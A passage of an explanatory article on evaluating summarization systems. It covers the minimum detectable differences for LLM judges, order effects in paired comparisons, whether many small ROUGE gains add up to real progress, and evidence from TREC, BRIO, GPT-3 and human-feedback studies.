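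The formula also omits bias that all the judges share. If every judge gives long answers higher scores, the judges will agree with each other, and the bias will not appear in *v*ₛⱼ. On the public benchmarks, answer length explained 13 to 17% of the variance between systems. A gain can therefore exceed the minimum detectable difference without being a real gain in quality.

### Published gains against the floor

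With one judge, one run and each benchmark's usual number of items, the minimum detectable difference on a 0 to 5 scale was 0.41 points for AlpacaEval 2, 0.54 for MT-Bench, 0.61 for Arena-Hard and 1.24 for Anand's own set. Anand also collected the main improvement from papers that compared systems with an LLM judge. The median gain among the 60 ratings that could be converted to the same scale was 0.28 points, smaller than the minimum detectable difference for any of the four sets.

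Most of the 60 gains come from other tests, whose floors nobody has measured. The fairest comparison uses the 17 gains on MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17, and all of them fell below that test's floor.

A gain below the floor doesn't prove that a system improved, but it is weak evidence that it did. If differences between systems vary as much as they did among Anand's 42 systems, the normal model used earlier for ROUGE implies that, for a gain of 0.17 on MT-Bench, there is about a two in three chance that judges in general would also favor the higher-scoring system.

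The floors may also be too high for some claims. Three of the nine judges were unrealistic choices: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a duplicate of another judge reached through a different provider. The other six, which Anand treats as the main panel, disagreed less relative to the differences between systems. If those differences were the same size for the six judges as for all nine, the MT-Bench floor with unlimited items would fall from 0.47 to about 0.29, which is still well above the typical MT-Bench gain.

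Many papers compare a model with a modified version of itself. A judge biased toward one version's style will probably be biased toward the other's too, so the bias would mostly cancel out, as BLEU's seems to when it is used to compare two versions of one translation system. Anand's floors, which are averaged over many different models, would be too strict for such a comparison.

The floors are lenient in another respect, because a true difference exactly as large as the floor would reach significance only half of the time. To have an 80% chance of being detected, the usual standard for human studies, a difference would need to be about 1.4 times as large as the floor.

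All of these numbers come from general chat benchmarks and shouldn't be applied directly to summaries. On *SummEval*, disagreement among LLM judges about systems was only 7 to 13% as large as the variance between systems, compared with 67% on MT-Bench for the full panel. The figure for the human experts was 34%, so the LLM judges agreed with each other more than the experts did. But *SummEval*'s older systems differ widely in quality, which makes any disagreement look small by comparison. Two modern summarizers would be much harder to tell apart.

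### Paired choices and the order effect

Anand found that judges agree much more when they choose between two answers than when they rate answers. In a smaller experiment, four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 items, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. Anand measures reliability as the share of the variance in system scores that comes from stable differences between the systems, and the conventional threshold is 0.8. Reliability was 0.986 for a single judge with unlimited items, compared with 0.60 for the full panel's ratings on MT-Bench. By this standard, one judge is enough to rank the systems reliably.

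Some evidence favors paired choices less strongly. Gao and colleagues found that, with a fixed number of queries, ratings worked slightly better than paired choices for strong judges but considerably worse for weak ones. Also, the win rates of Anand's systems ranged from 10% to 87%, and a method doesn't have to be very precise to rank systems that far apart.

For close systems, the smallest detectable difference is still large. With one judge and AlpacaEval 2's usual 805 items, it is 9.8 percentage points in win rate. The median gain in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points, and 37 of the gains (70%) were smaller than one judge could detect at their benchmark's usual size. With two judges, 27 (51%) were still too small to detect.

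Anand attributes this to the small number of items, but the published variances suggest that it comes from disagreement between the judges, which would leave a floor of about 9 points even with unlimited items. This estimate is rough because it comes from four judges and 11 systems with complete data, and the variances from the two presentation orders, taken separately, would give about 5 and 8 points. The 70% figure is uncertain for the same reasons.

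Paired choices also add an error from the order of the answers, which ratings of single answers do not have. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, more than the median published gain. The effect varied between systems, reaching 25 points for one, so putting every system in the same position against the baseline doesn't cancel it out.

The direction of the order effect can change with the task. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality, showing each pair in both orders. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changed with the order, it had chosen whichever text came first in 97% of cases for the school texts but in only 3% for the essays. Difficulty also affects how often judges reverse their verdicts. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), three of 16 judges did so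 at least 2.4 times as often on a harder benchmark, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so less often.

Brocai and Becker argue that such reversals are less damaging than they look, because most occur when two texts are almost equally good. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs furthest apart in quality and 66% of the closest. If a reversal counts as a tie, it does little harm to the overall ranking. This is reassuring when ranking many texts of varied quality, but not when judging a small gain, because most of the comparisons will then be between summaries of similar quality.

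### What to ask of a judged gain

Many papers omit the details a reader would need. Anand audited papers that compared systems with an LLM judge and found these rates of disclosure:

| Detail | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91% |
| Number of test items | 70% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 46% |
| Exact version of the judge | 39% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 20% |
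| Control of presentation order | 16% |

The judge model's name and version matter because a different judge can rank the systems differently. The same version needs to score both systems with the same prompt, so a copied baseline score is as risky here as for ROUGE. When the judge chooses between two summaries, it should compare every pair in both orders.

Running the same comparisons several times shows how much of a gain could come from the judge's inconsistency. In Han and Kim's study, the share of comparisons with the same result in all three runs ranged from 81% for GPT-6 Luna to 100% for Flash-Lite. Repeated runs measure this only if the judge generates a new reply each time. At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeated requests returned a stored copy of the earlier reply, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Once researchers know the size of this noise, a fixed budget is usually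 better spent on more judges and articles than on more runs.

The paper should state the minimum detectable difference next to the gain and calculate it from several judges, because one judge's scores can't show how much another would disagree. A second judge is also a useful check on the first, but both can be wrong when they agree. Haiku and Flash-Lite, the two best judges in Han and Kim's study, made the same mistake on the one pair that each got wrong. A small set of human judgments on the same kind of summaries is a better guide to which judge to trust.

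Finally, the judge should have played no part in building the system. If a summarizer is trained on one model's rankings, as with GPTRank, and the same model then judges the result, a higher score may only show that the summarizer has learned to produce what that model ranks highly. The same risk arises when a system is trained with ROUGE as its reward and then scored with ROUGE, or when researchers try twenty versions of a system and keep the one their judge scores highest. A judge from another company is safer for the final comparison, though it may share some of the first judge's preferences. All five of Han and Kim's judges, from three companies, rated systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than human voters did.

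## Whether many small gains add up to progress

If a half-point gain in ROUGE-1 has a 59% chance of being real, about four in ten such gains are false. Deutsch and colleagues nevertheless expect summaries to get better over time as long as researchers keep raising their scores. Their argument runs as follows:

1. ROUGE ranks systems fairly well when their scores are far apart.
2. Researchers keep publishing small gains, which over the years add up to a large gap between an early system and a late one.
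3. The late system is therefore probably better than the early one, even if many of the changes in between made summaries worse.

They offer this as a likely outcome and do not test it on the history of the field.

They compare the process with stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. Training aims to reduce the network's average error over all its examples. Finding the best direction to adjust the network would require a pass through every example, so the program estimates it from a small random batch, makes a small adjustment and draws another batch. The estimate is *g* = *G* + *e*, where *G* is the right direction and *e* is the estimation error from the choice of batch. A single adjustment can make the network worse, but *e* averages zero over many random batches, so the estimation errors mostly cancel while the movement along *G* accumulates.

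The errors don't cancel out if every estimate also contains the same error *c*. The network then moves along *G* + *c* on average, so further training moves it toward the wrong point. The comparison therefore supports the argument only if ROUGE's errors differ in direction from one gain to the next.

### Ten gains of half a point

The normal model for a single gain can be extended to a chain. Suppose that ten new systems appear one after another, each scoring 0.5 ROUGE-1 points above the last. Let *x*ᵢ be the ROUGE score of system *i* and *q*ᵢ its quality as people would judge it, so that

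*q*ᵢ = *k* *x*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ,

where *k* converts ROUGE points to the human scale and *e*ᵢ is the part of the system's quality that ROUGE misses. Over the whole chain, from the original system 0 to system 10, the real improvement is

*q*₁₀ − *q*₀ = 5*k* + (*e*₁₀ − *e*₀).

The errors of the nine systems in between cancel when the gains are added, because each error raises one of two consecutive gains and lowers the other by the same amount.

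If the last system's error is independent of the first one's, the chain is equivalent to a single gap of 5 points. If *b* is 2.3 points, as estimated from *SummEval*, the probability that the last system is better than the first is Φ(5/2.3), or 98%.

But new systems often build on old ones. Suppose each inherits its predecessor's error and adds an independent error of its own, as large as the error in a typical comparison of two systems. The expected improvement is still ten times that of one gain, but the uncertainty is now √10 times as large, so the probability that the overall improvement is real is Φ(√10 × 0.5/2.3), or 75%.

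| Half-point gains in a row | Errors cancel along the chain | Errors accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59% |
| 5 | 86% | 69% |
| 10 | 98% | 75% |
| 20 | over 99% | 83% |
| 40 | over 99% | 91% |

The right-hand column is probably too pessimistic. A system that keeps most of its predecessor's style should add only a small new error, which would fit with BLEU being much more reliable when it compares two versions of one translation system. If the new errors were half as large, the probability after ten gains would be 91%. The middle column is probably too optimistic, since BLEU agreed with people less than 90% of the time even at large gaps.

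Both columns assume that the errors have no common direction. Suppose instead that part of every gain comes from a change that raises ROUGE without improving the summaries, such as extra length that readers don't want. These are the probabilities after ten gains of 0.5:

| Part of each gain due to the shared error | Other errors cancel | Other errors accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 75% |
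| 0.25 points | 86% | 63% |
| 0.5 points | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 points | 33% | 45% |

In the last row, the summaries get slightly worse each time, and the shared error hides the loss. Lengthening the chain to forty such gains lowers the probabilities to 4% and 39%.

Length alone could account for an entire chain of gains this size, since Sun and colleagues found that it added about five points to the scores of random summaries. But that effect ends at about 100 words, so length can't keep producing gains indefinitely. An error without such a limit, such as a bias toward copying the wording of CNN/DailyMail highlights, could mislead researchers for much longer.

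### Progress with many false gains

Stochastic gradient descent also differs from research in that the training program makes every adjustment it computes, while researchers try many changes and publish the ones that raise the score. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) studied a process closer to research. A language model, Qwen3-4B, repeatedly rewrote the prompt for a set of reasoning tasks, and the program kept a rewrite only if it scored higher. The six kinds of task included chained sums and simple geometry, and a program checked the answers.

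In one experiment, all 100 rewrites in a run were judged on the same ten questions per task, and the model was shown which ones it had failed. Over 20 runs, accuracy rose by an average of 0.446 on those questions, on a scale of 0 to 1, and by 0.378 on separate test questions. Choosing among many rewrites using so few questions had inflated the gain, but about 85% of it was real. With 40 questions per task, the inflation nearly disappeared.

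Another experiment shows how many individual steps can be false. Hamm and Zhang began with a strong prompt, which left little room for improvement, and drew 50 new questions per task for each decision. They compared three rules for accepting a rewrite, with ten runs each:

| Gain required | Rewrites accepted | Accepted without a test gain | Average rise in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 120 | 54 | 0.037 |
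| 1 standard error | 39 | 9 | 0.034 |
| 2 standard errors | 12 | 4 | 0.013 |

With the loosest rule, 45% of the accepted rewrites brought no gain on the test questions, yet accuracy still rose. The count of 54 is approximate because the average rewrite gained only about 0.003, which is too small to classify every rewrite correctly using 3,000 test questions. Requiring a gain of one standard error removed most of the false gains with almost no loss, but requiring two standard errors discarded too many real gains.

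These results support the argument of Deutsch and colleagues about noise. They don't test for metric bias, because the score counted correct answers, which is what the prompts were supposed to produce. Scores on the full CNN/DailyMail test set, by contrast, have very little sampling noise and a large bias.

A rising average can also hide losses. In a third experiment, Hamm and Zhang tested two rules based only on average accuracy. In 13 of 30 runs, accuracy on at least one task fell more than 0.2 below its starting level at some point. In one of these runs, a single rewrite raised the average from 0.39 to 0.61 while accuracy on geometry dropped from 0.29 to 0.08. The losses had disappeared by the end of every run, but someone using the prompt before then would have noticed them. Summaries also have several qualities, and ROUGE could rise while one of them, such as factual accuracy, declines.

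### Gains that do not join up

For small gains to add up, each new system must also improve on the best earlier one. If ten papers each report a gain of half a point over the same old baseline, which scores 40, all ten systems score 40.5. The reported gains add up to five points, but the field has advanced by only half a point.

Reported gains in search engine research have not always added up to progress. Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, collected a decade of published results on test collections from TREC, a series of search contests. A short report on the survey, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, covers 108 papers from 1998 to 2008. Most claimed better search results, many with significance tests, but scores on the standard search task showed no upward trend. On one collection, a free search program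 called Terrier scored higher than all but four of the results published after its release in 2005.

Few readers could have noticed the stagnation, because the 108 papers used 83 different versions of the test collections, and researchers seldom compared their systems with the best earlier results. However, scores did rise over the years on one task, finding the key web pages on a topic.

Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) argue in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* that later writers exaggerated the survey's result. The best contest entries had often used a long description of what the searcher wanted, while many published systems worked from a short query. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared only short-query results, they found that on every collection they examined, some published systems beat the best contest score, and on two collections most did. Search had improved more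 than the original charts suggested, although many papers still relied on weak baselines.

Even a real gain over a weak baseline may not carry over to a strong one. Armstrong and colleagues switched common techniques on and off in one search engine and found that their benefits added up on average, but not in every combination. Kharazmi and colleagues applied six techniques for making results more varied to 71 contest entries. A significant gain on a weak entry poorly predicted the technique's effect on a strong one, and some strong entries got worse. Testing a technique on several weak entries did not make the prediction reliable.

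Small gains may not add up when the techniques behind them fix the same fault. A component that prevents repetition will help a summarizer that repeats itself, but not one that doesn't. Ten such components could each produce a real gain over a basic system, yet using all ten could improve it little more than using one.

The pattern persisted in search research. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019) recounts a critic's example of two papers whose neural search methods beat weak baselines but did no better than a well-tuned older method. A newsletter article, *Running Fast, Standing Still*, lists similar cases elsewhere in machine learning, including a 1997 language model design that outscored newer ones once researchers tuned it properly.

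Adding up reported gains can overstate progress even if every paper uses the best earlier system as its baseline. Suppose each team reports a half-point gain by comparing the best of ten training runs of its own system with a single run of the baseline. With the training noise measured for BART, picking the best run accounts for about 0.3 points of each gain. Ten such gains add up to 5 points, but the last system is only about 2 points better than the first. Scoring the first and last systems together is therefore safer than adding up the gains in between.

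Summarization also stagnated for a time. In *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues rescored the output of 13 systems on CNN/DailyMail, nearly all published in 2018. The LEAD-3 baseline scored 40.24 ROUGE-1. The 13 systems averaged 40.6, with five scoring below LEAD-3 and the best reaching 41.59. Despite their different designs, all 13 produced summaries that shared more words with the article's opening than with the reference summary.

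Kryściński and colleagues also read 200 summaries by systems that write their own sentences, and found factual errors in 60 of them. According to one summary, a teacher had opened fire at a school, when the teacher had tackled the gunman. Such errors barely affect ROUGE scores, and the usual human ratings at the time covered relevance and fluency. A series of small ROUGE gains in those years could therefore have come with no improvement in accuracy, or even a decline.

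### Better summaries with lower scores

Pretrained models such as BART and T5 then scored above this range, at over 44. Later models scored much lower, below the range, but people began to prefer their summaries.

An early example is OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They started with a model that had learned to imitate human-written summaries. They then asked people to choose between pairs of summaries, trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and adjusted the summarizer to produce summaries that the reward model scored highly.

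People preferred summaries from a model trained on human choices to the human-written references 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the references, 43% of the time. Yet the models trained on human choices had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the models trained to imitate the references. People preferred the new summaries partly because they were longer. With length held equal, people still preferred summaries from the largest model trained on human choices to the references about 65% of the time.

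ROUGE also became less useful for comparing individual summaries. When two summaries came from the models trained by imitation, people preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For summaries from a model trained on human choices, this fell to about 50%. The reward models still predicted people's choices between these summaries 62% of the time, so the summaries were not simply too similar to judge.

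In another experiment, Stiennon and colleagues tested how selecting summaries more strongly by a metric affects their quality. They drew *N* summaries of a post from one model, with *N* as high as 2,048, and kept the one with the highest score. When they selected by ROUGE, people's approval rose at first but soon peaked and then declined, although ROUGE scores kept rising. Approval peaked later and much higher when they selected by a reward model.

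This is an example of the shared error. While the summaries are poor, changes that raise ROUGE also improve them in people's judgment, but later the remaining ways to raise ROUGE no longer help. The test is harsher than ordinary research because it picks each summary by comparing it with the reference, which a published system has no access to. A reward model has the same weakness in a milder form. When the researchers optimized a summarizer too strongly against an early version of their reward model, the predicted scores rose while people liked the summaries less and less. To limit this, they collected human choices on the newest summaries and retrained the reward model several times during the project.

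By 2022, ROUGE scores and human judgments disagreed much more than before. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three systems: a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions; BRIO, which had the best published ROUGE scores; and T0, a model trained on many tasks, including summarization. Three people picked the best summary for each of 100 recent CNN articles and 100 BBC articles. The table shows how often a majority chose each system, with ties allowed.

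| System | Best on CNN | Best on BBC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 57% |
| BRIO | 36% | 20% |
| T0 | 8% | 30% |

On older articles with references, BRIO led GPT-3 by 6.6 ROUGE-1 points for CNN, 10.6 for the *Daily Mail* and 20.9 for XSum, which consists of BBC articles. According to the one-gain formula, even the smallest of these leads would mean a better than 99% chance that people prefer BRIO. Deutsch and colleagues had considered gaps of 5 to 10 points safe.

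GPT-3's summaries were longer, at about 68 words against 58 on CNN, which may have helped it. Readers' tastes also varied, and all three agreed that GPT-3 was best on fewer than 30% of the articles. But the argument that many small gains add up to progress requires ROUGE to be right about a gap this large, and ROUGE put the systems in the wrong order on both kinds of article.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) found that ROUGE was misleading mainly when used to compare large language models with BRIO and Pegasus, which had been trained on thousands of CNN/DailyMail references. Crowd workers rated summaries from ten large language models, as well as from BRIO and Pegasus, along with the reference summaries, for 100 articles from each of two datasets. On CNN/DailyMail, the correlation between ROUGE-L and relevance ratings (Kendall's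 tau) was 0.72, about as high as in studies of older systems. Among the large language models, a ROUGE-L lead of more than 5 points usually meant better ratings.

On XSum, ROUGE-L's rank correlation (tau) with human ratings was only 0.30 for relevance and −0.27 for faithfulness, the share of summaries consistent with the article. Poor references explain much of this. Human raters judged only 37% of XSum's references faithful, compared with 97% of the summaries by the best instruction-trained GPT-3. When Zhang and colleagues showed that model five references as examples, its faithfulness fell to 77%. When they computed ROUGE-L against new summaries by freelance writers, its correlation with faithfulness became clearly positive.

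Better references could therefore have prevented part of the failure. With the existing ones, a system's ROUGE score on XSum could rise because the system had learned to add made-up details like those in the references.

### How much came from following ROUGE

Summaries did improve between 2017 and 2022, and ratings of systems from different years show roughly when they improved. The first row below uses the expert ratings in *SummEval*. The other two rows combine ratings by Zhang and colleagues with ROUGE scores by Goyal and colleagues. Those two studies used different articles but apparently the same version of GPT-3. All three rows are for CNN/DailyMail.

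| Change of system | ROUGE-1 | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer Generator (2017) to T5 (2019) | +5.6 | +0.68 |
| Pegasus (2019) to BRIO (2022) | +3.5 to +3.6 | +0.02 |
| BRIO to instruction-trained GPT-3 (2022) | −6.6 to −10.6 | +0.20 |

The arrival of pretrained models fits the argument well, because a large rise in ROUGE came with a large rise in relevance. Deutsch and Roth (2020), in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, found a similar improvement without using human ratings. They compared the Pointer Generator with a 2019 system based on the pretrained model BERT, and counted how often a whole statement (a verb with its subject and object) matched the reference. The score for these matches rose 22%, from 5.8 to 7.1, while ROUGE-1 rose 7%, from 39.2 to 41.9.

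The 22% gain looks large partly because it starts from a low base. But it suggests that the improvement did not come only from matching more function words, for which the score rose by 5%. ROUGE may understate an improvement in content, because most of the words it matches are function words or show only that two summaries share a topic.

Pretraining, however, was a single large change rather than many small gains adding up. It spread through language processing because it helped with many tasks, and summarization researchers would probably have adopted it whatever metric they used. ROUGE correctly showed that it helped, but there is little reason to think that years of half-point gains led to it.

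The years from Pegasus to BRIO are a better test. ROUGE rose by about 3.5 points, or seven typical gains, over several steps that included GSum. If relevance had risen with ROUGE at the rate seen in *SummEval*, BRIO's summaries would have been about 0.45 points more relevant than Pegasus's, but the crowd workers saw almost no difference. Their ratings were also nearly the same for coherence (3.94 and 3.93) and faithfulness (94% and 97%), and were just as close on XSum.

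The gains may still have had some value. With 100 articles, the margin of error for the difference in relevance is probably around 0.2, so BRIO could be slightly better. Both systems scored close to 4.4 out of 5, which left little room for higher ratings, and the workers may have missed differences that experts would see. But an improvement of the expected size should have been visible. BRIO's training on summaries ranked by ROUGE may explain why it wasn't, because such training can create the kind of error that does not cancel.

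The last row shows an improvement in quality, even though ROUGE fell steeply. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to instruction training, because size alone did little. An instruction-trained GPT-3 with about 350 million parameters scored 4.26 for relevance on CNN/DailyMail without being given examples, while the original GPT-3, 500 times as large, scored 3.50 under the same condition. They could not tell which part of the training mattered. It may have been learning from human choices, better example summaries or practice on many tasks.

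Adding up the table can't show how much of the total improvement came from each of the two sources, because experts and crowd workers use the rating scale differently. But it is fairly clear that ROUGE gave the right result for pretraining, was probably of little use in the following years, and then gave the wrong result for instruction training. A researcher who trusted ROUGE throughout would have kept BRIO and rejected the system that most readers preferred.

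After 2022, the evidence from human judges is less consistent. Zhang and colleagues had six people compare the instruction-trained GPT-3's summaries of 100 articles with freelance writers' summaries of the same length, and overall they liked both equally. But *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that people clearly preferred human-written references to the summaries of much newer models. The two studies used different human summaries, so they can't show whether machine summaries have improved since 2022. To find out, the same judges would need to rate old and new systems on the same articles.

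Such a study would need far fewer judgments than testing every gain along the way. At the rate seen in *SummEval*, a rise of 5 ROUGE-1 points, or ten half-point gains, predicts an increase in relevance of 0.65. By Wei and Jia's formula, detecting that increase takes about 26 perfect judgments per system, while detecting the 0.06 expected from a single half-point gain takes 3,100. Even if the real improvement over ten gains were only a fifth of what ROUGE predicts, about 660 judgments per system would be enough to detect it.
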